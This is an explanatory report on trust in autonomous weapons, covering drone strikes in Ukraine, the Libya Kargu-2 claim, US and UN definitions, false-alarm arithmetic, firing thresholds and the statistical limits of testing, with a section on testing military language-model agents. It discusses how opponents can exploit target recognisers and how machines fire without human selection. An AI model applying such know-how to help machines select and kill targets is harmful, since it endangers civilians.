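# Trust in autonomous military robots: reliability, faults, countermeasures and machine decisions to fire

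## What does it mean for a machine to decide to fire?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Navies and air forces have used such weapons for decades, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react and missiles that home on enemy radar signals. In the 2020s, autonomous weapons became cheaper and able to look for a wider range of targets. A small drone with a camera and a commercial computer can now run a target recogniser, software that judges from sensor data whether an object is a target. Its targets may include trucks, fuel tanks and people.

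A machine "decides" to fire only in a loose sense. Its software computes a score for an object in view and compares it with a threshold that someone set beforehand, perhaps months earlier and far from the battlefield. If the score passes the threshold, the weapon attacks. People have decided what kind of object to attack and in what area, but nobody has looked at the particular object that the weapon hits.

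### One attack, step by step

An attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held village close to the Ukrainian border, shows the steps. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account, describes a two-man Ukrainian crew using a quadcopter called Bumblebee. Detection came when a reconnaissance drone picked up signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two other pilots had already tried to attack with ordinary drones and lost them to jamming. The Bumblebee's navigator handled classification and selection by comparing the camera picture with a digital map and confirming that the building in view was the right one. The pilot made the decision by saying "locked" and flipping a switch, and software steered from then on. Near the ground the drone lost all contact with its crew, but it kept the warehouse in the camera frame, corrected its course and blew up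 against the outer wall. Another drone filmed the hit, and the crew assessed that the Russians would have to move, though nobody could tell whether the blast had hurt any of them.

Software performed only one of the six steps, the firing. In an ordinary remotely flown drone, the pilot does even that, steering by video until impact. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode performs nearly all of the steps itself. Its radar finds an incoming object, its computer assesses from speed and course whether the object threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. A sailor chose the mode and can halt the gun, but may have only seconds to do it. A radar-hunting munition such as the Israeli Harpy circles over an area until its receiver detects the kind of transmission it is set to find, then dives on the source.

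The fifth kind of weapon chooses its own target by sight. In July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two other civilians. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the general area and that it then picked out its target, most likely propane tanks of a sort its software had learned to recognise. They found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage and no communication antenna. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the object-recognition code on the minicomputer was unencrypted and still readable. Readable code is better evidence than witnesses usually supply, but all of this comes from the Ukrainian side, and the choice of the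 tanks is an inference. The missing antenna rules out radio control, but a pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable. Ukrainian air-defence commanders say its absence only made them suspect autonomy, and that further forensic work then confirmed it.

| Step | Remotely flown drone | Drone guiding itself to a chosen target | Ship's gun, automatic mode | Radar-hunting munition | Drone choosing its own target |
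|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, by video | Person, sometimes with software help | Machine, by radar | Machine, by radio receiver | Machine, by camera |
| Classify | Person | Person | Machine, by speed and course | Machine, by matching the signal | Machine, by recogniser score |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person, at the moment of lock | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine | Machine |
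| Fire | Person steers to impact | Machine steers to impact | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person, often through another drone | Machine and crew | Person, later | Person, later, if at all |

### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense classifies these weapons by whether the machine or an operator selects the target. It issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". This class includes supervised autonomous weapons, which have controls that let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer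 itself in, as long as the operator chooses the target. By these definitions, the Bumblebee was semi-autonomous and the ship's gun is a supervised autonomous weapon.

The new definition replaces "human operator" in the 2012 version with "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change is smaller than it looks, because the Department now defines an operator as a person. In a working paper, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) likewise notes that the definition still reserves the operator's judgement to a human.

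The term "specific target group" matters more. The Department uses it to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. A munition that searches for any radar of a given type is therefore autonomous, while the same munition launched at one radar that an operator has located is semi-autonomous. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, falls close to the line between the two. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays Ukraine's account that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route with the help of AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. If planners had picked out particular aircraft on those airfields, the drones were attacking a specific target group. Drones that searched for any bomber would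 not be, though their code might be nearly identical.

The Department counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The category therefore depends on how people use the missile, and an inspector could not determine it by taking the missile apart.

The directive excludes some weapons that look autonomous to a layperson, especially mines. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, calls landmines "essentially simple autonomous weapons". The Department requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Most autonomous weapons need extra senior approval, but supervised guns that defend crewed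 ships against sudden attack are exempt.

### Why states have no agreed definition

Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Governments have tried to agree on a definition for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Their expert group reached provisional consensus on a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), whose central phrase describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The delegates attached the usual condition that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

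Each word in that phrase is disputed. The American definition does not include "identify". A weapon is easier to exclude if it must perform three functions to qualify instead of two, so adding the verb raised fears that it would narrow the scope. The Chair restored it and added a sub-paragraph to calm those fears, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. "Lethal" has divided delegations for a decade. China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States want to keep the word because the group's mandate contains it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. But lethality depends on who is nearby. The same munition that would kill a radar's crew at their posts kills nobody if the radar is unattended. For the 2026 talks, the Chair dropped the text that defined "lethal".

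According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair takes a "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the attackers themselves have determined, so a weapon that picks objects from a mere category still counts as autonomous. This is close to the American reading. The document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that he was still suggesting changes to the paragraph on 31 August 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the paragraph workable and urged states not to weaken it.

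The wording matters because any later ban or limit would apply to whatever the definition covers. A state that already owns defensive guns and homing munitions has a reason to prefer a narrow definition. France and several others have answered that a definition can be wide without banning everything it covers. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block an outcome, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In November 2026 the member states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

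### What is in use

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems and stresses how little some of them share. Weapons that make the final choice of target within limits set by people are well established. They include the Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, and the American long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out one vessel in a group. "Last mile" modules, which finish an attack on a target that a person chose, have spread quickly in Ukraine. Uncrewed combat aircraft designed to fly whole missions beside human pilots, such as Boeing's Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, are still in development. The German firm Helsing has let software fly a Gripen jet, with a person on board as a safeguard, and fight a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Drone swarms that coordinate their own attacks have not arrived, but Wood and colleagues think they look close.

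Weapons that choose their own targets by camera are the rarest. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (The Decoder, April 2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found none on the Ukrainian battlefield. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who know their own weapons better than Russia's. The Zaporizhzhia strike came three months later, and Ukrainian military intelligence had already described a Russian drone, the V2U, that selects targets with the same family of Nvidia computer. The CSIS finding therefore no longer holds, but such weapons are probably still few. Activists who want them banned told CNA's reporters that armed drones have struck on their own in select instances but have not been widely rolled out.

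Many accounts place the first such attack in Libya in 2020. The claim rests on two paragraphs in a 548-page report (United Nations, 2021) by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which tracks breaches of the arms embargo. The Panel said that forces allied to the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" them. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The Panel added that users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

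That passage shows that the Panel believed the Kargu-2 was in Libya and could attack unaided, but does not establish that one ever did. The "or" means that remotely piloted drones may have done the hunting. The Panel named no date, place or victim of an autonomous strike, and its annex on the weapon is a single infographic. One footnote covers the whole passage and lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, published analyses and social media commentary. An article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook attributes "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces to these attacks, but in the Panel's text those words directly follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refer to those systems. The article also notes that a person can fly the Kargu-2 manually. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to the title of Shephard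 Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) stresses that the Panel never said for certain that such a system had killed anyone. The Libyan case may have been the first autonomous attack, but the evidence for Zaporizhzhia is much stronger.

### From an image to a score

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, and adds the results, through many layers. To train the network, engineers feed it thousands of images that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs agree with the labels. Once trained, the network draws boxes around parts of an image and gives each box a label and a score. The last step is often a formula such as s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),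 which converts any number z into a score between 0 and 1. If z is 0 the score is 0.5, and if z is 3 it is about 0.95.

The score is a true probability only if about 95 of every 100 objects that score 0.95 are what the label says. Training does not guarantee this, least of all for scenes unlike the training images. Wood and colleagues raise this worry about the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose recogniser was trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that these frames would make roughly four to nine hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because neighbouring film frames are almost identical, while engineers choose training images for variety. It would be more useful to know how many different seasons, backgrounds and camouflage patterns the frames contain.

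Somebody must then choose the firing threshold, the score at which the weapon attacks. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon miss fewer targets but hit more things that are not targets, and raising it does the opposite. No setting eliminates both errors unless the recogniser separates targets from other objects perfectly.

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects along a road, 10 of which are enemy vehicles. Its recogniser seems accurate, since it finds 95% of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags only 2% of the other objects.

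- Correct alarms: 95% of 10, or 9.5.
- False alarms: 2% of 990, or 19.8.
- Share of alarms that are targets: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8), or about 32%.

Only about a third of the alarms are for real targets. If the weapon attacked at every alarm, it would hit about twenty wrong objects and fewer than ten right ones. This happens because targets are so scarce that 2% of the other objects outnumber 95% of the targets. Over an armoured column, where 500 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same recogniser would raise 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be right.

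Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the recogniser also misses more targets. Suppose it now finds only 80% of the ten targets and wrongly flags just 0.2% of the other objects. It then raises 8 correct alarms and about 2 false ones, so about four in five alarms are correct, but it misses two enemy vehicles. To keep the 95% detection rate and also have 95% of alarms correct, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 of the other objects.

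These figures show why a "false alarm rate" is unclear unless we know what it is a percentage of. The Decoder cites a CSIS figure of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound. If this means that 1.6% of alarms are false, the network is excellent. If it means that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, most alarms could still be false. In the road example, the rate is 68% by the first definition and 2% by the second.

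The right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the true probability that an object is a target, M the harm from sparing a target and F the harm from hitting something else. The expected harm is p × M from holding fire and (1 − p) × F from firing, so firing does less expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a commander judges a wrongful hit nine times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should hold its fire when p is below 0.9. A low threshold makes sense for a ship under missile attack, where M is enormous, and a high one makes sense over a road with civilian traffic, where F is enormous. Someone has to choose the values of F and M, so setting a threshold involves a moral judgement even when the person doing it thinks of it as engineering. The US Department of Defense openly accepts this trade-off, writing that minimising failures "does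 not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

### Reliability, trust and calibrated trust

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should under stated conditions, so the same weapon can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the weapon, and it may be higher or lower than the weapon's reliability warrants. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the weapon is in the situation at hand.

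An operator who watched the recogniser over armoured columns would have seen it get 98 out of 100 right and would have good reason to trust it. If he trusts it as much on the road, he will be badly wrong, and no fault light will come on. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and found two errors described in the literature: people accept a machine's output when they should not, or they monitor and override it so constantly that they gain little from it. They call both errors "automation bias", but this report follows the more common usage and keeps the term for the first, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Cools and Maathuis also conclude that nobody can fully assure the reliability of such a weapon, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and war presents situations that the designers did not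 foresee. Even a careful operator will therefore find it hard to calibrate his trust, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the weapon is.

### Why militaries want such weapons

Jammed links are the most immediate reason to give drones more autonomy. According to CSIS figures reported in The Decoder, drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot flies all the way. One or two drones can therefore do what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures are strong evidence for letting a drone guide itself to a target that a person has chosen, but weaker evidence for letting it choose the target, which helps only when the link fails before a person can pick one.

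Speed is the oldest and best-established reason to let a machine decide to fire, since no crew can aim by hand at several missiles arriving together. Wood and colleagues warn that in air combat the human may come to look like a bottleneck, and that commanders will feel pressure to reduce human input. Another reason is numbers, which matter most to the smaller army. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes one person can control many drones at once if each drone needs fewer decisions from that person.

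These advantages come with three worries. The first is unproven reliability. A detection rate of 95% or a false alarm rate of 2% was measured in a test, and a battlefield may differ from the test in ways that nobody recorded. The second is countermeasures. An opponent who learns the features the recogniser detects can hide them, or put them where they don't belong. The third is wrongful fire. In the road example, the false alarms are twenty vehicles with people in them, none of which a person chose as a target.

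## Can testing show that an autonomous weapon is reliable?

Testing can show that an autonomous weapon rarely fails in the conditions that testers tried, although this takes many trials even for a single condition. It reveals much less about the conditions they left out. In war, an opponent also chooses some of the conditions and has good reason to choose ones that the testers missed.

### How many trials without a failure?

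Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of failing in any one trial, where a failure might be an attack on something that is not a target. If the trials are independent, the probability that the weapon gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to rule out every value of p that would have made such a record unlikely. The usual standard for "unlikely" is 5%, so the tester solves

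(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Thirty firings without a failure support only the claim that the weapon fails less than about one time in ten. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 trials, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. Even a weapon ten times better than required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and so needing more trials.

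Those 3,000 trials support a claim about one condition or one fixed mixture of conditions. An army may want the same assurance for ten, such as desert, snow, forest and town, by day and by night. If results in the desert can't be used to predict results in snow, testers need 3,000 trials without a failure in each condition, or 30,000 altogether. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly leaves 300 per condition, which can't support a claimed failure rate better than 1 in 100 for any of them. An average can also hide a high failure rate in one condition. A weapon that never failed in nine conditions but failed once in every 100 attacks in snow would average 1 failure in 1,000 across the ten, and a unit fighting in snow would experience ten times that rate.

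Testers can run fewer new trials by using what they already know. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. If testers count 2,000 failure-free trials of an earlier version in full, the new version needs only 1,000 more. But this assumes that both versions fail at the same rate, and retraining a neural network may change every weight in it.

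### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers knew about this limit long before drones used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines software on which lives depend, such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement for such systems is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which works out to one failure in about 10 billion hours of operation. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

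Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls and extend the curve. They tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The Department of Defense still recommends such curves to judge whether a system is improving and when it might be good enough, but warns that most of the models ignore changes in the environment.

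The other way to get around the limits of testing is redundancy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a vote. If each version failed once in 1,000 inputs, independently of the rest, two given versions would fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli found no way to show by experiment that failures are independent at such low rates, and they thought the arguments for assuming independence were weak. The same objection applies to a weapon that checks one target recogniser against another. If engineers trained both on similar pictures, a misleading picture may well cause errors in both.

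The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than this. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate, and narrowing the margin to 5% would multiply the distance by sixteen. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds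 of years to drive.

A clean record over a shorter distance can be weak evidence of safety. According to Automotive Fleet, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

Neither calculation applies directly to weapons, because armies may accept much higher failure rates. A requirement of 1 in 1,000 per attack is far less strict than one in a billion, and 3,000 trials are expensive but possible for a cheap drone. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also disputes the general pessimism about software. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He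 adds that those who only follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

Butler and Finelli identified an exception that fits target recognisers. Testing need not take so long if a system rarely receives new input in use but each input can be run quickly in a test. In their example, a system that receives one input a month can be tested in 16 days if each input takes a tenth of a second to run. A computer can likewise score 3,000 stored pictures in minutes. It is harder to find 3,000 independent, correctly labelled pictures that represent the battlefield.

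The amount of testing needed also depends on what testers count as a trial. A drone that examines its surroundings ten times a second during a ten-minute search looks 6,000 times. If each look had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the drone would almost certainly raise at least one before it landed. Keeping the risk at 1 in 1,000 for the whole flight would require a rate of one in 6 million per look, and testers would need about 18 million pictures without a false alarm to support that rate. In practice, neighbouring frames resemble each other, so false alarms cluster and testers need fewer pictures. The reduction depends on the scene, and testers have to measure it.

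### Why trials differ from battle

An autonomous weapon has to cope with everything that a human operator would otherwise notice and adjust for. The Department of Defense lists what could vary: temperature, cloud, wind, sun angle, vegetation, buildings, snow, pedestrians, wildlife, other traffic, and the actions of enemy and friendly forces. These also vary in number, distance and timing. The department estimates that a system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Testing a billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years.

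Testers do not need to try every combination of settings if only a few factors interact at a time. Ten factors with ten settings each give 10 billion combinations, but only 4,500 pairs of settings. Each trial covers 45 pairs, so a well-designed set of perhaps a few hundred trials can include them all. The designed experiments that American defence regulations require are based on this idea. Testing pairs works if failures come from one or two factors at a time, such as low sun on wet ground, but it can miss a failure that requires five factors together.

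Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this is enough. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. They argue that advanced autonomous systems respond so irregularly to small changes in their inputs that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage. They add that testers cannot even choose a representative sample, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A designed experiment can reveal which factors hurt performance, but estimating a battlefield failure rate from the results also requires knowing how often each condition occurs there.

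A weapon's overall failure rate is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by how often it is used in that condition. For example, a weapon might wrongly attack in 0.1% of trials in clear air and 5% in smoke. If testers run 90% of their trials in clear air and the rest in smoke, they measure an overall rate of about 0.6%. In a battle where half its use is in smoke, the overall rate is about 2.6%, even though its rate in each condition is the same as in testing. An opponent who learns about the weakness can raise the overall rate further by producing more smoke.

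This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. In harder cases the new condition did not appear in the tests, so testers have no rate for that condition to weight. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for fully marked American roads that then has to drive on the left in Britain, or on unmarked roads. It also describes a vision system that appears to recognise stop signs but responds to a certain shade of red. The system passes its tests as long as every red object in them is a stop sign.

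A recogniser's confidence scores are a poor guide to such problems, because they can stay high while its accuracy collapses. A firing threshold that was sensible on the test range then allows the weapon to fire at the wrong things. This could happen if the recogniser was trained on pictures of vehicles from the side and the drone's camera now views them from above.

Testers have the least data about the enemy. The Department of Defense acknowledges that no realistic data exist on how adversaries would behave in a future war, and that adversaries hide their capabilities and deliberately mislead American observers. Testers may have only a handful of pictures of the enemy's newest tank, while they can photograph their own tanks from every side in every season. They can generate artificial pictures, but must then show that these resemble real ones. Companies may also refuse to hand over their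 training data, which prevents independent testers from checking whether the test pictures resemble those used to train the network.

Friendly forces also cause distribution shift when they use weapons in new ways. The Department of Defense recounts that the GBU-12, an American laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other fixed targets, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Soldiers often win by improvising like this. With an autonomous weapon, though, a new use may expose the recogniser to scenes that nobody tested it on, with no pilot to compensate.

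An average failure rate can also hide the risk of many machines failing together. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across an entire force. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might mean that one attack in every thousand goes astray, scattered over months, or that on one foggy morning in a thousand, every drone in the air attacks the wrong vehicles. Both patterns give the same average, but the second is far more dangerous, and trials held on a few clear days could miss it.

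Not every autonomous function is hard to test. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold and pose no new problem for testers. A defensive gun that fires according to an object's speed and course is more like those brakes than like a drone that looks for trucks, because testers can try much of the range of speeds and courses. The gun may still shoot at a friendly aircraft whose course resembles a threat's, but testers know which variables to examine.

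### Simulation and the search for failures

Since live trials are few, testers also use simulations that run faster than real time to cover huge numbers of situations. The Department of Defense recommends alternating these simulations with a small number of realistic trials to check whether the same tests give the same results outside the computer. Testers compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because a simulation can get the average right and still produce too few extreme cases.

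Testers can combine computer simulation with trials on a range, in what the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real equipment in a real place, "virtual" usually means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means that both the people and the equipment are simulated. A test team might fly one real drone over an empty range while software feeds it data on a simulated enemy column and nineteen simulated companion drones. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding real ones as the system matures. Mixed trials are safer and cheaper than building a mock battle, and they let testers try things they could never do for real, such as sending a weapon towards a crowd.

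A simulation shows how the weapon behaves in the simulated world. Live checks are needed to show that it behaves the same way in the real one, and the rule of three applies to them as well. Suppose a million simulated flights contain no failure, and testers choose 30 of them at random to fly for real. Even if all 30 match the simulation, up to one in ten of the million could still disagree with reality, and in the worst case every disagreement is a failure. Testers can improve on this worst case when they understand where a simulation is likely to go wrong. They usually understand this well for flight, where the physics is long established, but much less well for how a network will classify a synthetic picture of a truck under netting.

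Simulation also has practical limits. Some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed, so speeding it up makes the results less realistic. Detailed terrain or many interacting machines slow the computer down. The Department of Defense accepts simulation as a complement to live testing but not as a replacement.

A better way to use a simulator is to search for failures. Software can vary the light, weather, terrain and sensor noise automatically, producing far more scenarios than people could write by hand. Other programs search for conditions where a small change causes a large change in behaviour, because the boundary between safe and unsafe operation often lies there. Testers then try the worst cases on a test range. In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail.

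This kind of search can prove that a fault exists, which is more useful to an engineer than another thousand successes, but it cannot prove that no faults remain. Its results also don't give a failure rate, because the software deliberately picks the worst cases. If it finds 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, the weapon might fail on one flight in twenty or one in 20,000, depending on how often those situations arise in use. The search also covers only the ranges that people set, so a program set to vary snowfall between none and light will not test the weapon in a blizzard.

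### Proofs, certificates and assurance cases

Formal verification can show that a system meets a requirement in every case, including those no tester would think of, which no number of trials can do. Engineers describe the system and its required behaviour mathematically, then use software either to check every state the model can reach or to construct a proof that the design meets the requirement. They could prove, for instance, that the system never sends the release command while the navigation software places the weapon outside its permitted area, or while the recogniser's score is below the threshold.

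But the proof covers only the model of the system and the written requirement. If the satellite receiver reports a false position, the release logic can work exactly as proved and still release the weapon in the wrong place. The most important requirement, that a weapon attack only real targets, can't be stated mathematically in terms of pixels, because nobody can define the set of all pictures that show an enemy truck. Engineers train a network to recognise targets largely because they lack such a definition. The Department of Defense cautions that formal methods become expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. They are best suited to the simple software around the recogniser.

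Officials can narrow what testing has to show by certifying an autonomous weapon task by task. Armies already qualify their people in stages, and officials can do the same for a machine, approving it for a few tasks and adding more as evidence accumulates. They might approve it to attack warships on the open sea long before they approve it to attack vehicles near a town. If the approved task involves one condition instead of ten, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough instead of 30,000.

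Such a certificate can show that a weapon performed a defined task to a defined standard. Its value depends on whether the tests captured the task and whether commanders respect its limits, and the history of the GBU-12 suggests that crews under pressure will not always do so. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. An examiner can pass a driver after a short test because people generalise in roughly known ways, so someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat. A network that has learned to respond to a shade of red may not generalise in this way.

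An assurance case organises all this evidence around a main claim, such as "this weapon attacks only armoured vehicles inside the assigned area", which is broken into smaller claims about navigation, recognition and the release mechanism. Each smaller claim is accompanied by evidence from trials, simulations or proofs, and an argument for why that evidence supports it. The case also lists possible defeaters, meaning facts that would undermine a claim. A serious one would be "None of the test pictures contains snow". The Department of Defense values the method because it lets those who must approve a system see the basis for their confidence. The department acknowledges that the resulting document can be intricate, and that combining the parts into an overall level of confidence involves judgement.

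Sparrow and colleagues defend the approach by pointing to explosives. The military fields systems that contain explosives only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic accident very low, typically below one in a million or one in 10 million. Engineers rely on analysis because trials could never show this, since the rule of three would require 3 million or 30 million of them. Soldiers live alongside the resulting systems. It is therefore not improper to trust a weapon more than its trials alone can support.

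The analogy with explosives is limited because engineers have much less basis for predicting how a trained network will behave. They can use chemistry and mechanics to predict what heat or a fall will do to a particular explosive, and they can add physically separate safety devices to prevent an accident. The Department of Defense notes that trained components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their output, so knowledge of them comes mainly from extensive testing of the complete system. An assurance case for an autonomous weapon can therefore have strong evidence about the fuze and navigation but weak evidence about how the weapon decides what is a target, which could severely limit the case's value.

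Sparrow and colleagues want instruments that record each stage of a weapon's decision, so that evaluators can check whether a correct attack happened for a correct reason. A weapon that attacks a bus may have misperceived the bus, perceived it correctly but reasoned badly about its status, or chosen the wrong action. Trials that record only hits and misses cannot distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. With such instruments, a recogniser that picks out tanks by the mud around them would fail the evaluation even with a perfect score. They concede that the necessary tools were still an open problem in 2018, and in 2025 the Department of Defense still described this kind of instrumentation as emerging and short of resources.

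### What language-model agents add

Militaries have begun to buy software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent receives a goal, decides which steps to take, uses databases and other programs, and keeps notes as it works. These agents advise commanders at headquarters on matters such as which unit to send where. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing.

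Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could fulfil such promises. They collected 240 documented test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that the practices rely on about the system under test. They concluded that the properties of AI agents weaken all eight.

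One of the eight is the assumption behind the rule of three, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent with a memory carries something from each trial into the next, so by trial 3,000 the testers may be examining a different system from the one they began with. Wiping the memory between trials would make them independent again, but the agent that headquarters uses will keep its memory. Long tasks add to the problem. If errors are independent, twenty steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time will all succeed about 98% of the time. But an agent's mistake at step three becomes the input to step four, so its errors are not independent.

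Testers also lose control of the inputs. In one scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent tracks activity at sea and decides for itself which sensors to consult when information is missing. If testers change the weather, the agent may consult different sensors, and the testers can no longer tell which change caused a different result. In another scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving a unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers following a conventional plan might class both moves as "unit reassignments" and check only one, although a mistake about the second could lose the battle.

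Richard and colleagues argue that broad claims about the whole system lack support, but that narrower ones remain possible if testing methods mature. Testers could support claims about an agent within a bounded mission, judge its whole sequence of actions as well as the outcome, enforce hard limits while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies from one run to the next. Some evidence would have to come from use after fielding, and approvals would have expiry dates.

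The researchers reached these conclusions by reasoning from documents and a dozen interviews. They ran no tests on agents, and they note that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also excluded older kinds of machine learning, so their findings do not apply directly to a drone whose recogniser stays fixed between updates. The findings would begin to apply if an agent chose which drones to launch and which targets to send them against.

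### Does combat use supply the missing data?

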